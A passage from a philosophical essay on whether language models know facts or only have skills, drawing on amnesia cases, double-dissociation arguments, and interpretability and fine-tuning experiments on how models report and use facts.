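Several philosophers, including Wallis, Devitt and Glick, have used this research to argue against intellectualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their argument roughly as follows:

1. The procedural memory system is distinct from the declarative one.
2. The procedural system alone encodes know-how for movements.
3. The declarative system alone encodes knowledge of facts.
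4. Therefore, some know-how does not require knowledge of facts.

De Brigard rejects the first premise, in part because H.M. learned some new facts. In a 2004 experiment, H.M. saw pairs of names and had to say which belonged to a famous person. He was right for 92% of people who had become famous before his operation and 88% of those who had become famous after it. He could also give quite precise information about 12 of the later celebrities, which is hard to explain as just a feeling of familiarity with their names.

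The case of another patient, L.S.J., also casts doubt on the first premise. According to Neuroscience News' *How a Woman With Amnesia Defies Conventional Wisdom About Memory*, she lost much of her factual knowledge, such as which artists made famous works and which companies used which logos, but kept facts related to her skills in art, music, flying and driving. If memory divides cleanly into a system for facts and a system for skills, it is not obvious why she kept those facts.

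Critics of the second premise point out that H.M. needed verbal instructions each time he traced the star, and could not do the task on purpose without them. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, distinguish motor acuity, the precision of a movement, from the choice of which movement to make. They accept that acuity may improve without knowledge of facts. But they argue that being skilled also involves knowing what to do, and H.M. had to get that knowledge from the experimenters.

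It is also unclear how H.M. improved at all. *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training* cites evidence that people's unconscious adjustments to their movements work against them in mirror-reversed tasks, even after a few days of practice. If H.M. had only these adjustments to rely on, he should have struggled.

Opponents of intellectualism can still make the weaker claim that know-how involves more than declarative knowledge, which Stanley and Krakauer seem to accept. Yuri Cath replies on behalf of intellectualists that procedural representations might be required for know-how without being part of it, just as a singer needs lungs but lungs are not part of knowing how to sing.

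The instructions H.M. received are like a prompt. If researchers damage a model's memory for a fact and then test whether it can still use the fact, they must keep the fact out of the prompt. Otherwise the model could succeed by reading the fact there, and the researchers might conclude that the ability to use it had survived in the weights.

The third premise is plausible only if people must be able to put their factual knowledge into words. Stanley and Krakauer describe a punch-drunk boxer who is good at fighting left-handers but cannot explain how. He can still swing his fists and say "this is how you fight a southpaw". If that counts as putting his knowledge into words, then most know-how can be put into words too. If it does not, then neither can much ordinary factual knowledge, since people often need words like "this" and "that" to express it. Stanley and Krakauer agree with the philosopher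 Robert Stalnaker that asserting a fact is only one of many actions that can show someone knows it.

The functional-split view needs only a weaker version of something like the first premise, because it allows separation to come in degrees. De Brigard's evidence that the two memory systems overlap therefore weakens the argument against intellectualism more than similar overlap in a language model would weaken the functional-split view.

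### How one damaged process can look like two

Someone with a damaged knee might walk normally but be unable to run. As Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) point out in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, the knee still plays a part in walking. Running puts more demand on it, just as using a fact can put more demand on a model than reporting it does.

Suppose a single process retrieves facts and succeeds with probability $p$. A direct question takes one retrieval, so the model answers it correctly with probability $p$. A chained question takes two, so if they succeed or fail independently, the probability is $p^2$. In the undamaged model, $p = 1$ and both scores are 100%. If damage lowers $p$ to 0.6, accuracy falls to 60% on direct questions and 36% on chained ones. With five retrievals in the chain, accuracy would be only about 8%. Researchers would see that the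 model could still report most facts but could hardly use them, even though the damage affected only one process.

However, no pair of interventions on this process could produce a positive $d$. If $A$ lowers $p$ more than $B$ does, $A$ harms both reporting and using more, so one of the two differences in the formula is negative. The same holds for any single resource that two tasks share, provided that losing more of it never improves performance on either task. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, credits this general point to the psychologist Tim Shallice.

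The measure $d$ compares the effects of two interventions on the same set of prompts. A less careful test would count it as a double dissociation whenever one damaged copy of the model is better at reporting than at using and another is better at using than at reporting. Suppose light damage leaves a model with 90% on reporting and 60% on using, while heavy damage leaves it with 10% and 30%. These scores would pass that test, but the heavily damaged copy is worse at both tasks, so one process could produce all four scores if reporting withstands light damage and then drops sharply.

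The simple two-retrieval model cannot explain every gap. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-7B answered almost every direct question correctly. If retrieval had worked equally well at both steps of the chained questions, Qwen would have got about 99% of them right, but it failed most of them. Within the chain, it must have failed to retrieve or use facts that it could recall when asked for them one at a time.

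Which ability survives also matters. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. H.M. fitted this theory, because his short-term memory was intact and his long-term memory was not. The patient K.F., whom Davies also discusses, did not fit it. He could repeat only the first of two digits he heard, yet he could commit new material to long-term memory normally.

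A similar theory about language models would be that a model can use a fact only by first retrieving it as it would for a report. The model might then be able to report a fact without being able to use it, but never the reverse. Finding facts that a model can use but not report would therefore be more informative than finding another model that recites facts it cannot apply. Chater makes a related point about reading disorders, where even a single dissociation can challenge some theories. He thinks each case has to be judged on its merits, alongside other evidence.

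### Double dissociations without modules

Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, said one was needed to prove conclusively that different brain areas have specific functions. Davies argues that a double dissociation proves nothing by itself. Researchers infer separate components because these would explain the findings well, but there might be a better explanation. For example, both tasks might use the same two components, with the first task depending more on one and the second task more on the other. Partial damage to each component would then produce a double dissociation, even though neither task has its own component.

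David Plaut demonstrated something like this in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). He wanted to explain two patients' reading disorders without assuming that the brain reads abstract and concrete words with different modules. One patient, C.A.V., could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while the other, P.W., could read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones. Plaut used a connectionist network he had built with Shallice, which mapped a word's spelling to its meaning and then to its pronunciation, using the same connections for both kinds of word.

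The network represented meanings as patterns of features, and concrete words had more features than abstract ones. A group of "clean-up" units corrected small errors in these patterns, which helped concrete words most. Abstract words depended more on the connections that led from spelling towards meaning. So when Plaut removed some of those connections, the network usually did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones. When he removed connections to the clean-up units, it usually did worse on concrete words. Random damage in either place could also produce the opposite pattern.

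Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network, which had one set of connections from spelling to meaning and another between the units that represented meaning. They trained ten versions on 80 words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one set at a time. At every level of damage to the connections from spelling to meaning, some copies did worse on abstract words and others on concrete ones. Copies with damage to the other set almost always did worse on concrete words. The researchers take this as a sign of a partial division of labour, which emerged in training without anyone designing it.

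Training can create the same appearance without any damage to a finished network. McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, trained a single network to form the past tenses of English verbs, and it learned both regular verbs like "liked" and exceptions perfectly. They then trained two impaired versions:

| | Regular verbs | Exceptions |
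|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of connections removed before training | 75% | 22% |
| Regular ending hidden 60% of the time in training | 38% | 97% |

With regular verbs standing in for reporting and exceptions for using, $d$ is 37 points. The network had no module for either kind of verb. Sparse connections made it harder for the network to learn the combinations of sounds that mark an exception, and hiding the regular ending removed examples it could have learned from. Fine-tuning a language model on facts in only one form might produce a double dissociation for similar reasons.

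Some of these results may partly reflect the size of the networks. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria found that single units in a small network can matter so much that they act like modules. Removing them at random can then produce convincing double dissociations, which turn into single dissociations as the network grows. He suggests that researchers may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. In Juola and Plunkett's *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, the apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve of performance. Someone who damages a network at random enough times and reports only the most striking cases is likely to find a few in each direction.

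Bullinaria still thinks that the two places Plaut damaged contribute in different proportions to reading the two kinds of word, so he does not dismiss the result as an effect of size. The only disagreement he sees is over whether to call those places modules. Similarly, a high $d$ in a language model is evidence of a functional split, which is what the functional-split view claims, but not of one circuit that only reports knowledge and another that only uses it. To show separate circuits, researchers would have to trace what each component contributes to each task.

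Researchers who study language models have some advantages over neuropsychologists in testing whether two functions are separate. Davies notes that inferences from patients assume that healthy minds all have the same basic structure, and that brain damage removes parts of that structure without adding new ones. With a language model, researchers can try hundreds of interventions on exact copies and check whether the results repeat. They can also choose the interventions before seeing which prompts fail, which avoids a circularity found in research on word production. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) finds that this research uses the same error patterns both to define two stages and to show that they are separate.

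### Two skills, or a skill and a fact?

Suppose researchers do all this and find one circuit for reporting the location of Dallas and another for using it. A supporter of the skill-only view can reply that the model has two skills. Some people can sing a song but can't play it on the piano, and others can play it but can't sing it. Nobody would conclude from this double dissociation that the singers know a fact and the pianists have a skill. On this view, the circuit that produces the sentence "Dallas is in Texas" doesn't count as knowledge-that merely because its output is a statement.

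This reply is an objection to calling the two functions knowing-that and knowing-how, because a reporting circuit that could only produce that one sentence would itself be a narrow habit. The reply is compatible with the functional-split view, which claims only that there are two functions.

Cohen and the neuroscientist Howard Eichenbaum later proposed that a memory is declarative if it is flexible, meaning that a person can use it in settings unlike the one in which they learned it. By this criterion, a memory can be procedural even if a person expresses it in words. The severely amnesic patient E.P. slowly learned to supply the last word of unfamiliar three-word sentences, but he did not seem aware of knowing the answers, and he could not supply them when the experimenters replaced the middle word with a synonym. He had learned to complete statements that could be true or false without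 learning any facts.

The flexibility criterion therefore reverses the obvious labels for the two circuits. A model that can recite a fact only in the words of its training text is like E.P., and its reporting circuit is a poor candidate for "knowing that". A circuit that applies the fact to new questions is a better candidate, even if the model never states the fact. But flexibility also comes in degrees, and a model with many narrow habits might pass a test of it. To guard against this, researchers would need prompts that differ from anything in the model's training in ways they had specified in advance.

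Deleting a component does not show whether it carries the content of the fact that Dallas is in Texas or is merely needed for getting the answer right, since deleting almost any important component makes answers worse. A more telling test would be to alter the component so that it represents Dallas as being in Illinois. If it carries the content, the model should then say that Dallas is in Illinois, give Springfield as the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and change its answers about the state's governor and neighbours to match. This pattern would be hard to explain as damage to a skill, because the model would be reasoning competently from a false belief about Dallas.

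A component that passed this test would affect both reporting and using, so it could not belong to only one of the two circuits. The strongest candidate for the name "knowing that" would be a state that both reporting and using depend on.

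## Two other answers: one shared state, or many mechanisms

Supporters of the shared-state view look for one state behind everything a model does with a fact, but supporters of the many-mechanisms view expect them to find many partly overlapping mechanisms.

### Tacit knowledge

In 1990 Martin Davies, the philosopher who later wrote about double dissociations, asked what it would take for a connectionist network to know a rule that nobody had written into it. His answer was that a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule describes a structure inside it that produces its outputs, but nobody can simply read the rule off it. Budding explains that this falls between explicit knowledge and mere conformity to a rule. A program that looks up "Paris is the capital of France" in a database has explicit knowledge. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs happen to fit the rule. Suppose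 a network sorts photos of cats and dogs, and all the cats have both pointy ears and slitted pupils. The network conforms to a rule about ears and to a rule about pupils, and you can't tell from its answers which feature it uses.

Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. Budding illustrates them with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

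- Semantic description: the network's inputs and outputs must represent something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- Causal systematicity: where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one mechanism must produce all of them. Davies calls it a "causal common factor". Every sentence that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris should go through one mechanism, and every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate through another.
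- Syntactic structure: inputs with the same meaning must share some physical property, such as a pattern of activation, that sends them to the same mechanism.

Causal systematicity is the main condition. A network that had memorised each sentence separately could give the same answers as one with a common factor and still fail this condition. Researchers can tell the two apart by intervening. If they alter the common factor so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, every answer about the tower's location should change, whereas altering one memorised sentence should change only the corresponding answer.

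This also answers an objection W.V. Quine raised to Noam Chomsky's claim that speakers tacitly know rules of grammar. Quine asked how anyone could tell which rules guide a speaker when several sets of rules fit everything the speaker says. On Davies's account, rules that fit the same outputs can still imply different results when someone interferes with the mechanism.

Davies thought networks with distributed representations fail the condition of syntactic structure. Such a network represents a word as a pattern of activation across many units, and the pattern varies with context. "Coffee" has slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", for example. If the inputs about coffee have no property in common, nothing ensures that they reach the same mechanism.

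Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. Language models turn words into vectors (lists of numbers), and words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Budding argues that this similarity is enough to steer related inputs into the same processing. Similarity is a much weaker condition than Davies's, and two inputs could have similar vectors and still go through different mechanisms, so the argument needs evidence from interventions.

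Budding's main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues. They corrupted a model's activations until it no longer gave the right answer, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The MLP components in the middle layers were important. They then edited the weights of one of these components so that it linked the Eiffel Tower to a different city. The model gave the new location in response to paraphrases as well as the original sentence, and most of its answers about other things stayed the same. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model generated text in which people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate.

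Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits didn't carry over to paraphrases, and some affected unrelated facts. Hase and colleagues also found that edits elsewhere worked about as well as edits at the place located by tracing, so a successful edit doesn't establish where the model stored the fact.

Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense also differs from knowing-that. Whether a network is causally systematic depends on which inputs and outputs we consider. As before, prompts in set $R$ ask for a fact, and prompts in set $U$ require the model to use it. Paraphrases of a question about the Eiffel Tower all belong to $R$. If one mechanism handled everything in $R$ and a separate one handled $U$, the network would still count as systematic about $R$. Supporters of the shared-state view need a single mechanism behind both sets. The answer about the Brandenburg Gate belongs to $U$, but it is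 only one example.

### The route from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question from $U$ that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They built an approximate copy of the model in which 30 million artificial units, called features, replace the MLP neurons. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They drew a graph of which features activated which, grouped related features, and then tested the graph by changing those groups in the original model.

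In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that push the model to say the name of a capital. The latter combine with the Texas features to push it to say "Austin". The shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin runs alongside this route.

Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for saying a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model continue the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. So the model represented the place in the question partly separately from what the question asked about that place.

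The researchers also ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find out which features represented California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained "Dallas" and the shortcut presumably still favoured Austin. The researchers had changed which state the model was reasoning about without damaging its ability to name capitals.

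The swap does not show how much the model normally relies on the Texas features, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the replacements. They had to activate some replacements more strongly, and none of these represented a US state.

The experiment also doesn't show that the model knows where Dallas is in the sense that supporters of the shared-state view mean. The Texas features represent Texas, not the fact that Dallas is in it. That fact corresponds to the step from Dallas to Texas, which the researchers traced only in questions about capitals. To show that reporting the fact and using it have a common cause, someone would also have to alter the same step while the model answers "Which state is Dallas in?"

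### One state behind several answers

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether one state affects many kinds of answer in newer Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they worked out which change to the residual stream would, on average over a thousand prompts, make the model more likely to say that word immediately or later. This gave them a vector for each word, such as "France" or "China". They could then swap the amounts of two of these vectors in the residual stream without changing the rest of it.

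Swapping France for China in prompts that asked for France's capital, language and continent made the model give the answers for China. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Swaps also worked on concepts that the prompt never mentioned. The model said that the animal that spins webs has 8 legs, but it said 6 after "spider" was swapped for "ant". Across 50 prompts with a hidden step like this, swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

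These rates are far below what we would expect if one vector controlled every answer. Some of the shortfall may come from the method, because swaps tended to fail when the original concept's vector was weakly present.

Another of their experiments compares reporting and using more directly. The model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped the vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed a question about the passage. It then said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and asked for the currency used before the euro, it named the franc instead of the peseta. But when it had to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed when the passage contained a stray French sentence. The results were similar for all eight passages the researchers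 tried.

So reporting the language and reasoning about it depended on the same state, as the shared-state view would predict, but writing in the language did not. This is close to the traditional distinction between knowing that and knowing how, since the model could be wrong about which language the passage was in and still know how to write Spanish. In a related test, the model broke lines of text at the right width with no sign of the vectors for numbers, which appeared only when it had to answer a question about the line's length.

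However, Gurnee and colleagues found their vectors by looking for what makes the model produce a word, so their method partly built in the link with reporting. The link with reasoning is the more impressive result because the method did not build it in. The model also inferred the language from the prompt, and a fact learned in training might behave differently.

If training produces shared states for facts, the strong conclusion of the skill-only argument is false, even if models have no separate store for facts. Whether a model knows a fact would depend on how many procedures can use the state for it, as with SHRDLU's definition of a steeple, not on where or in what format the network stores that state.

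Awkwardly, the shared-state view implies that a network could answer every question about Dallas correctly, using thousands of unconnected habits, and still not know that Dallas is in Texas. Nobody could discover this by talking to it. Some people will think that a system with such good answers knows where Dallas is, however it produces them.

### Many mechanisms

Philosophers Matthieu Queloz and Pierre Beckmann think that people look for a single state because they are used to thinking about other people. Someone who can explain a task can usually also do it and spot mistakes in it, so it is natural to trace these abilities to one source. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Queloz and Beckmann argue that language models are different. They compare a model to a jury whose members are all replaced every morning. Each new panel, which stands for a layer of the model, reads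 the notes that earlier panels left on a table, which stands for the residual stream, and adds its own. Some jurors are experts and others rely on crude rules of thumb, nobody is in charge, and on the last day the jury has to give one verdict. They write mainly about understanding, but they say that the same complications affect claims about what a model knows.

The Dallas circuit is one of their examples. The label "Texas" in the simplified graph stands for a family of related features, and at least two routes lead to "Austin". They also mention Claude's method of adding two-digit numbers, in which one pathway estimates the total and another finds the last digit.

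Some of their evidence comes from damaging models. GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, can complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Certain components called attention heads copy the name into the answer. If researchers suppress one of them, backup heads in later layers compensate. McGrath and colleagues named this the hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

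Backup components make it harder to interpret tests for a double dissociation. Suppose an attention head helps a model both to report a fact and to use it. If researchers delete the head and a backup takes over only its role in reporting, the model gets worse at using the fact but not at reporting it. The researchers could then wrongly conclude that the head played no part in reporting. To avoid this mistake, they need to check whether other components changed their activity after the deletion.

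### Several circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, challenge the idea that a task has only one circuit. They treated GPT-2 as a network of roughly 32,500 connections between components and searched for a small set that could do the task with John and Mary while every other connection contributed nothing. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. This gave them two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Each chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either circuit.

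Unlike backup heads, these connections are already active when nobody has damaged the model. Chen and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for why there are so many circuits. In a simplified version, let $c_e$ be the amount that connection $e$ adds to the score for "Mary" over "John". A circuit $S$ then has the score

$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{e \in S} c_e,$$

and it gives the right answer whenever this total is positive. A network with thousands of connections has so many possible subsets that a great number of them will have nearly the same total, even if they have few members in common. The simplification is that each connection contributes the same amount whichever others are present, which is true of a real model only approximately and over small changes.

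When the researchers ran the search 20 times, only 11 of the 7,382 connections that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in all of them. They conclude that the circuits have no indispensable core. But those 11 connections alone achieved over 90% accuracy, and just three of them achieved 86.7%. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two cut its accuracy to about 31%. When the researchers barred the search from using the three, it found no circuit that did the whole task with more than 80% accuracy.

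The researchers did find good circuits without the three connections when they split the task by the order of the names. But if the right answer always comes first, a circuit can succeed by picking the first name, which is a different skill from working out who received the drink. The experiment is therefore good evidence that no single connection is essential, but weaker evidence that the circuits share nothing important. It also doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses any of these circuits as a unit, because the researchers tested each one with the rest of the model silenced.

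Even so, the finding is a problem for anyone who wants to identify a single reporting circuit. Suppose researchers find one circuit for stating where Dallas is and another for using that fact, and the two overlap by 5%. That low overlap wouldn't by itself be strong evidence for a functional split, because Chen and colleagues found an overlap of 4.1% between two circuits for the same task. Researchers would first have to search several times for each task and show that circuits for different tasks overlap less than circuits for the same task.

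### What replaces a single seat of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann do not conclude that models understand nothing. Instead of a single seat of understanding, they look for what they call "sound circuitry", meaning some combination of features and circuits that mirrors the relevant structure of a subject well enough to get reliable results. On their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if:

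- it contains sound circuitry for the task;
- the case activates that circuitry;
- the model applies the circuitry correctly to the case;
- the circuitry controls the output, and less reliable mechanisms do not outweigh it.

A model can use different circuitry, all of it sound, in different cases. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its circuitry is) from its hold (how reliably that circuitry determines what the model does).

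Vafa and colleagues trained a small model on the turns that taxis make in Manhattan. It nearly always predicted legal turns, but its predictions sometimes implied streets that could not exist, and it did badly when the researchers forced detours. They concluded that it had not recovered the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas later extracted an accurate map from the model's activations. They traced the errors to the mechanism that tracks the taxi's location, which became unreliable on unfamiliar routes. If they are right, the model had learned the street map but did not always apply it correctly.

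A model can also use the right circuit but have other mechanisms override it. Researchers have found a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid, but models are still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "all vegetations are institutions". This happens because mechanisms that respond to the argument's content outweigh the circuit that responds to its form.

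Such cases suggest several reasons why a model might state a fact but fail to use it. It might lack the circuitry to use the fact, or have suitable circuitry that stays inactive, gets the wrong input or is overridden by a competing mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann think any of these could be why GPT-4o failed to follow a rhyme scheme it had just explained.

This definition could make it too easy to credit a model with understanding, because a large network might always contain sound circuitry somewhere. The condition about control reduces that risk, since circuitry that never affects the output doesn't count. But applying the definition requires detailed study of a model's internals, which researchers have done for only a few tasks.

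Some of the evidence that Queloz and Beckmann cite also supports sharing. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, uses the same set of 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for calculations with months, weekdays and hours. They had expected it to add months using a special representation with 12 positions. These tasks share a procedure, not a fact, but the example shows that training can lead a model to reuse one mechanism widely.

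The two views also overlap. A shared state could consist of many features, like the Texas group, provided that changing them together changes both how the model reports a fact and how it uses it. Evidence against the shared-state view would show that reporting a fact usually depends on one group of mechanisms and using it depends on another.

### The view that models know nothing

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think this discussion wrongly assumes that language models know things. Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, reply to Yildirim and Paul, who credited language models with instrumental knowledge and perhaps some worldly knowledge. They point out that a map doesn't know the way home and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. The knowledge belongs to the people who use these tools to navigate and calculate. They think a language model is the same sort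 of thing.

Goddu and colleagues reject the premise that a model is the kind of thing that can have knowledge. On their view, a model is not an agent, so it has no tasks of its own and does not really do anything. This rules out knowing-how as much as knowing-that, so they disagree with the skill-only view as much as with the shared-state view.

They also argue, separately, that no amount of prediction can provide causal understanding, which people develop by acting and seeing what difference their actions make. Someone who sees lights on a wall go green, yellow, red, green, yellow, red can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or what would change it. They add that psychologists normally use "instrumental knowledge" for what people and animals learn from the effects of their actions, and that Yildirim and Paul have therefore misapplied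 the term.

The argument about prediction is less convincing than the one about agency. Text is full of descriptions of causes and of what happened when people intervened, so a model trained on it has much more to go on than someone who sees only coloured lights. Many models now also go through reinforcement learning, which adjusts them according to the results of their outputs. That is closer to learning from the consequences of action, although Goddu and colleagues could reply that the goals still belong to the people who designed the training.

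Better performance would not refute the argument about agency, because even a perfect map doesn't know the way home. Queloz and Beckmann argue from the user's needs. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a model needs to know whether the model has tracked how the disease causes its symptoms or has only matched familiar phrases. They argue that trying to draw this distinction in purely statistical terms brings back the concept of understanding under another name. Goddu and colleagues might answer that a doctor also needs to know whether a thermometer is reliable, and nobody thinks that requires asking what the thermometer understands.

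Whether or not language models know anything, we can still ask whether reporting information and using it are separate in them. A road atlas knows nothing, but its index can give the wrong grid reference for a town that its maps show in the right place, or the reverse, and the difference matters to a driver. Someone who agrees with Goddu and colleagues can therefore read the findings about language models as findings about how a tool works.

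### What each position leads us to expect

The four positions differ most clearly in their experimental predictions. The predictions in the skill-only row rest on the assumption that practice improves only the practised skill and similar ones. The shared-state predictions apply only to facts the model really knows.

| Position | Stating a fact without using it | Shared internal parts | Transfer in training |
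|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-only | Common when the model has practised only statements of the fact | Shared only as far as the tasks resemble each other | Weak, except to tasks similar to those in training |
| Functional-split | Possible, and so is using a fact without stating it | Some parts matter much more to one function than to the other | Training can improve either function and leave the other behind |
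| Shared-state | Rare, and due to some other problem, such as a missing second fact | Altering one state changes reports and uses to match | Strong in both directions if training changes the shared state |
| Many-mechanisms | Patchy, and dependent on wording and context | Partial overlap that varies from case to case, with backups | Uneven, since training may only change which mechanisms win |

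## Stating without using, and knowing without stating

The four positions differ on how often a model that can state a fact will fail to use it. The experiment in which Dai and colleagues taught models new facts gives detailed evidence on this.

### Teaching a model something new

The facts came from STaRK, a knowledge base with a biomedical part and an academic part. Each fact links two things by a relation, such as a drug and the gene it targets. Before fine-tuning, none of the six models could answer more than 6% of a sample of direct questions about these facts. The researchers fine-tuned the models only on direct questions, then tested them on two kinds of question that combine several facts.

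The chaining questions have the same form as the one about Dallas and Austin. For example, a model learns that the gene IGFBP3 is active in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question is which drug targets the genes active in the embryo. The model has to get from "embryo" to IGFBP3, which isn't in the question, and from there to mecasermin.

In the intersection task, the model has to find what two things have in common. It learns separately that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB carries the drug propiolactone, along with distracting facts, such as that acitretin can cause tinnitus. The test question is which protein carries both drugs. This is easier than it looks because both training questions have the same answer as the test question, so a model could ignore one of the drugs and still be right. Chaining is therefore the better test of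 whether a model can use what it has learned.

Dai and colleagues measure the failure in two ways:

$$\Delta A = A_{\text{mem}} - A_{\text{gen}}, \qquad \Delta T = T_{\text{gen}} - T_{\text{mem}}.$$

The accuracy gap, $\Delta A$, is the difference between a model's accuracy on direct questions and on combined questions at the end of training. The time lag, $\Delta T$, is the number of extra epochs (passes through the training material) the model needs to reliably answer a combined question after memorising its facts.

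When Qwen-2.5-7B learned 1,000 biomedical facts at once, it scored 77.4% on intersection questions and much lower on chaining questions. The accuracy gap was about 22 points for intersection and 87 points for chaining.

To measure the lag, the researchers taught a fresh copy of a model only the facts behind a single question, and repeated this for 100 questions of each kind. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, Qwen-2.5-1.5B took an average of about 11 epochs to memorise the facts for a chaining question and 17 to answer it. The second average understates the lag because it excludes the roughly two-thirds of questions that the model never learned to answer. Training all the weights raised the final chaining score to about 60% for two Qwen models, but the score stayed near 30% for two Llama models.

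A model can fail to combine two facts even when they are the only new facts it has been taught. Teaching it more facts makes it worse at combining them. When taught between 100 and 10,000 new facts, Qwen-2.5-3B memorised almost all of them but never correctly answered more than 18% of the questions that required combining facts.

### Moving the model's own state

Dai and colleagues suspected that the models had the facts but did not deliver them to the layers that do the reasoning. They tested this with a form of activation patching that they call self-patching:

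1. Give the model a chaining question and save the residual stream at the starting entity, such as "embryo", after every layer.
2. Run the same question again and stop at some target layer.
3. Replace the state at "embryo" with the state saved from a different layer, the source layer.
4. Let the model finish, and check whether it now gives the right answer.
5. Repeat this for every pair of source and target layers.

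Qwen-2.5-3B has 36 layers, so there are 1,296 pairs of source and target layers. In 36 of these, the two layers are the same, so nothing changes. In the final column below, a question counts as correct if any pair produced the right answer.

| Model and facts | Direct questions | Chaining | Chaining, best patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, biomedical | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, academic | 98.2% | 6.8% | 31.0% |
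| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, academic | 97.5% | 7.2% | 22.2% |

The most effective patches moved a state from an early or late layer into a middle one. Patches into the last layers had no effect, presumably because the model had already passed on any information it would use from the word "embryo". In a separate set of failed runs, patching the starting entity worked much better than patching a random word, with average scores of 0.64 and 0.14.

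The researchers also took the state of the starting entity from the direct question the model had trained on and copied it into the chaining question. The pairs of layers that worked were largely the same as before, with a correlation of 0.80. This is some of the study's best evidence for the shared-state view, because it suggests that a state the model forms when reporting a fact could also help it use that fact.

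Self-patching can also show how a fact spreads through a model during training. The researchers looked back at runs in which the model eventually learned to answer the chaining question. When the model had just memorised the facts, at least one patch restored the right answer in 73% of the Llama runs and 63% of the Qwen runs. Without a patch, the models answered correctly in only 12% and 5% of them, respectively. As training continued, patching worked between more pairs of layers, until the model needed no patch.

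In the failed runs this spread stopped too early. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the model having hardly any errors left to learn from once it answers the direct questions almost perfectly, so its weights stop changing.

### How much the patching shows

A patch only moves the model's own states around, so its success supports the idea that reporting a fact and using it draw on the same content, and that the model routes this content badly when it has to reason.

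But the researchers knew the answer to each question when they chose the best pair of layers for it. With more than a thousand attempts per question, some successes could be luck. As a control, they patched in the state of an unrelated entity, which raised Qwen-2.5-7B's chaining score from 12.4% to 19.4%. That is far below 50.4%, but the control always used the same layer as source and target, so it had only one attempt per layer. It would probably have scored higher with as many attempts as the real patches.

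A patch can also give the model extra computation, because a state patched from layer 27 into layer 18 passes through the layers in between a second time. Some of the improvement might come from this extra processing rather than from better routing. This can't be the whole explanation, because patches from early layers to middle ones also worked, and those skip layers.

Even with the best patch for each question, Qwen-2.5-7B still missed half of the biomedical chaining questions and more than two-thirds of the academic ones. Dai and colleagues point out that they patched only one place in the question, so they may have missed information stored elsewhere. There may also have been nothing usable to find for many of these questions.

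Asking Qwen-2.5-7B to write out its reasoning in two steps also raised its chaining score, but only to 39.0%, compared with 50.4% for the best patches. Since the model can answer both direct questions, we might expect it to score close to 100% when it answers them one after the other. Formatting may explain part of the shortfall, because the researchers marked an answer wrong if it lacked the requested label. The two-step instruction also cut the intersection score from 77.4% to 39.8%.

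### A training remedy

A more practical test of the routing explanation is to change the training, which requires no knowledge of the answers to the chaining questions. Dai and colleagues added a term to the quantity that fine-tuning tries to minimise:

$$\text{loss} = \text{error on direct questions} + \lambda\,\frac{\lVert h_{\text{mid}} - h_{\text{late}} \rVert^2}{\lVert h_{\text{late}} \rVert^2}.$$

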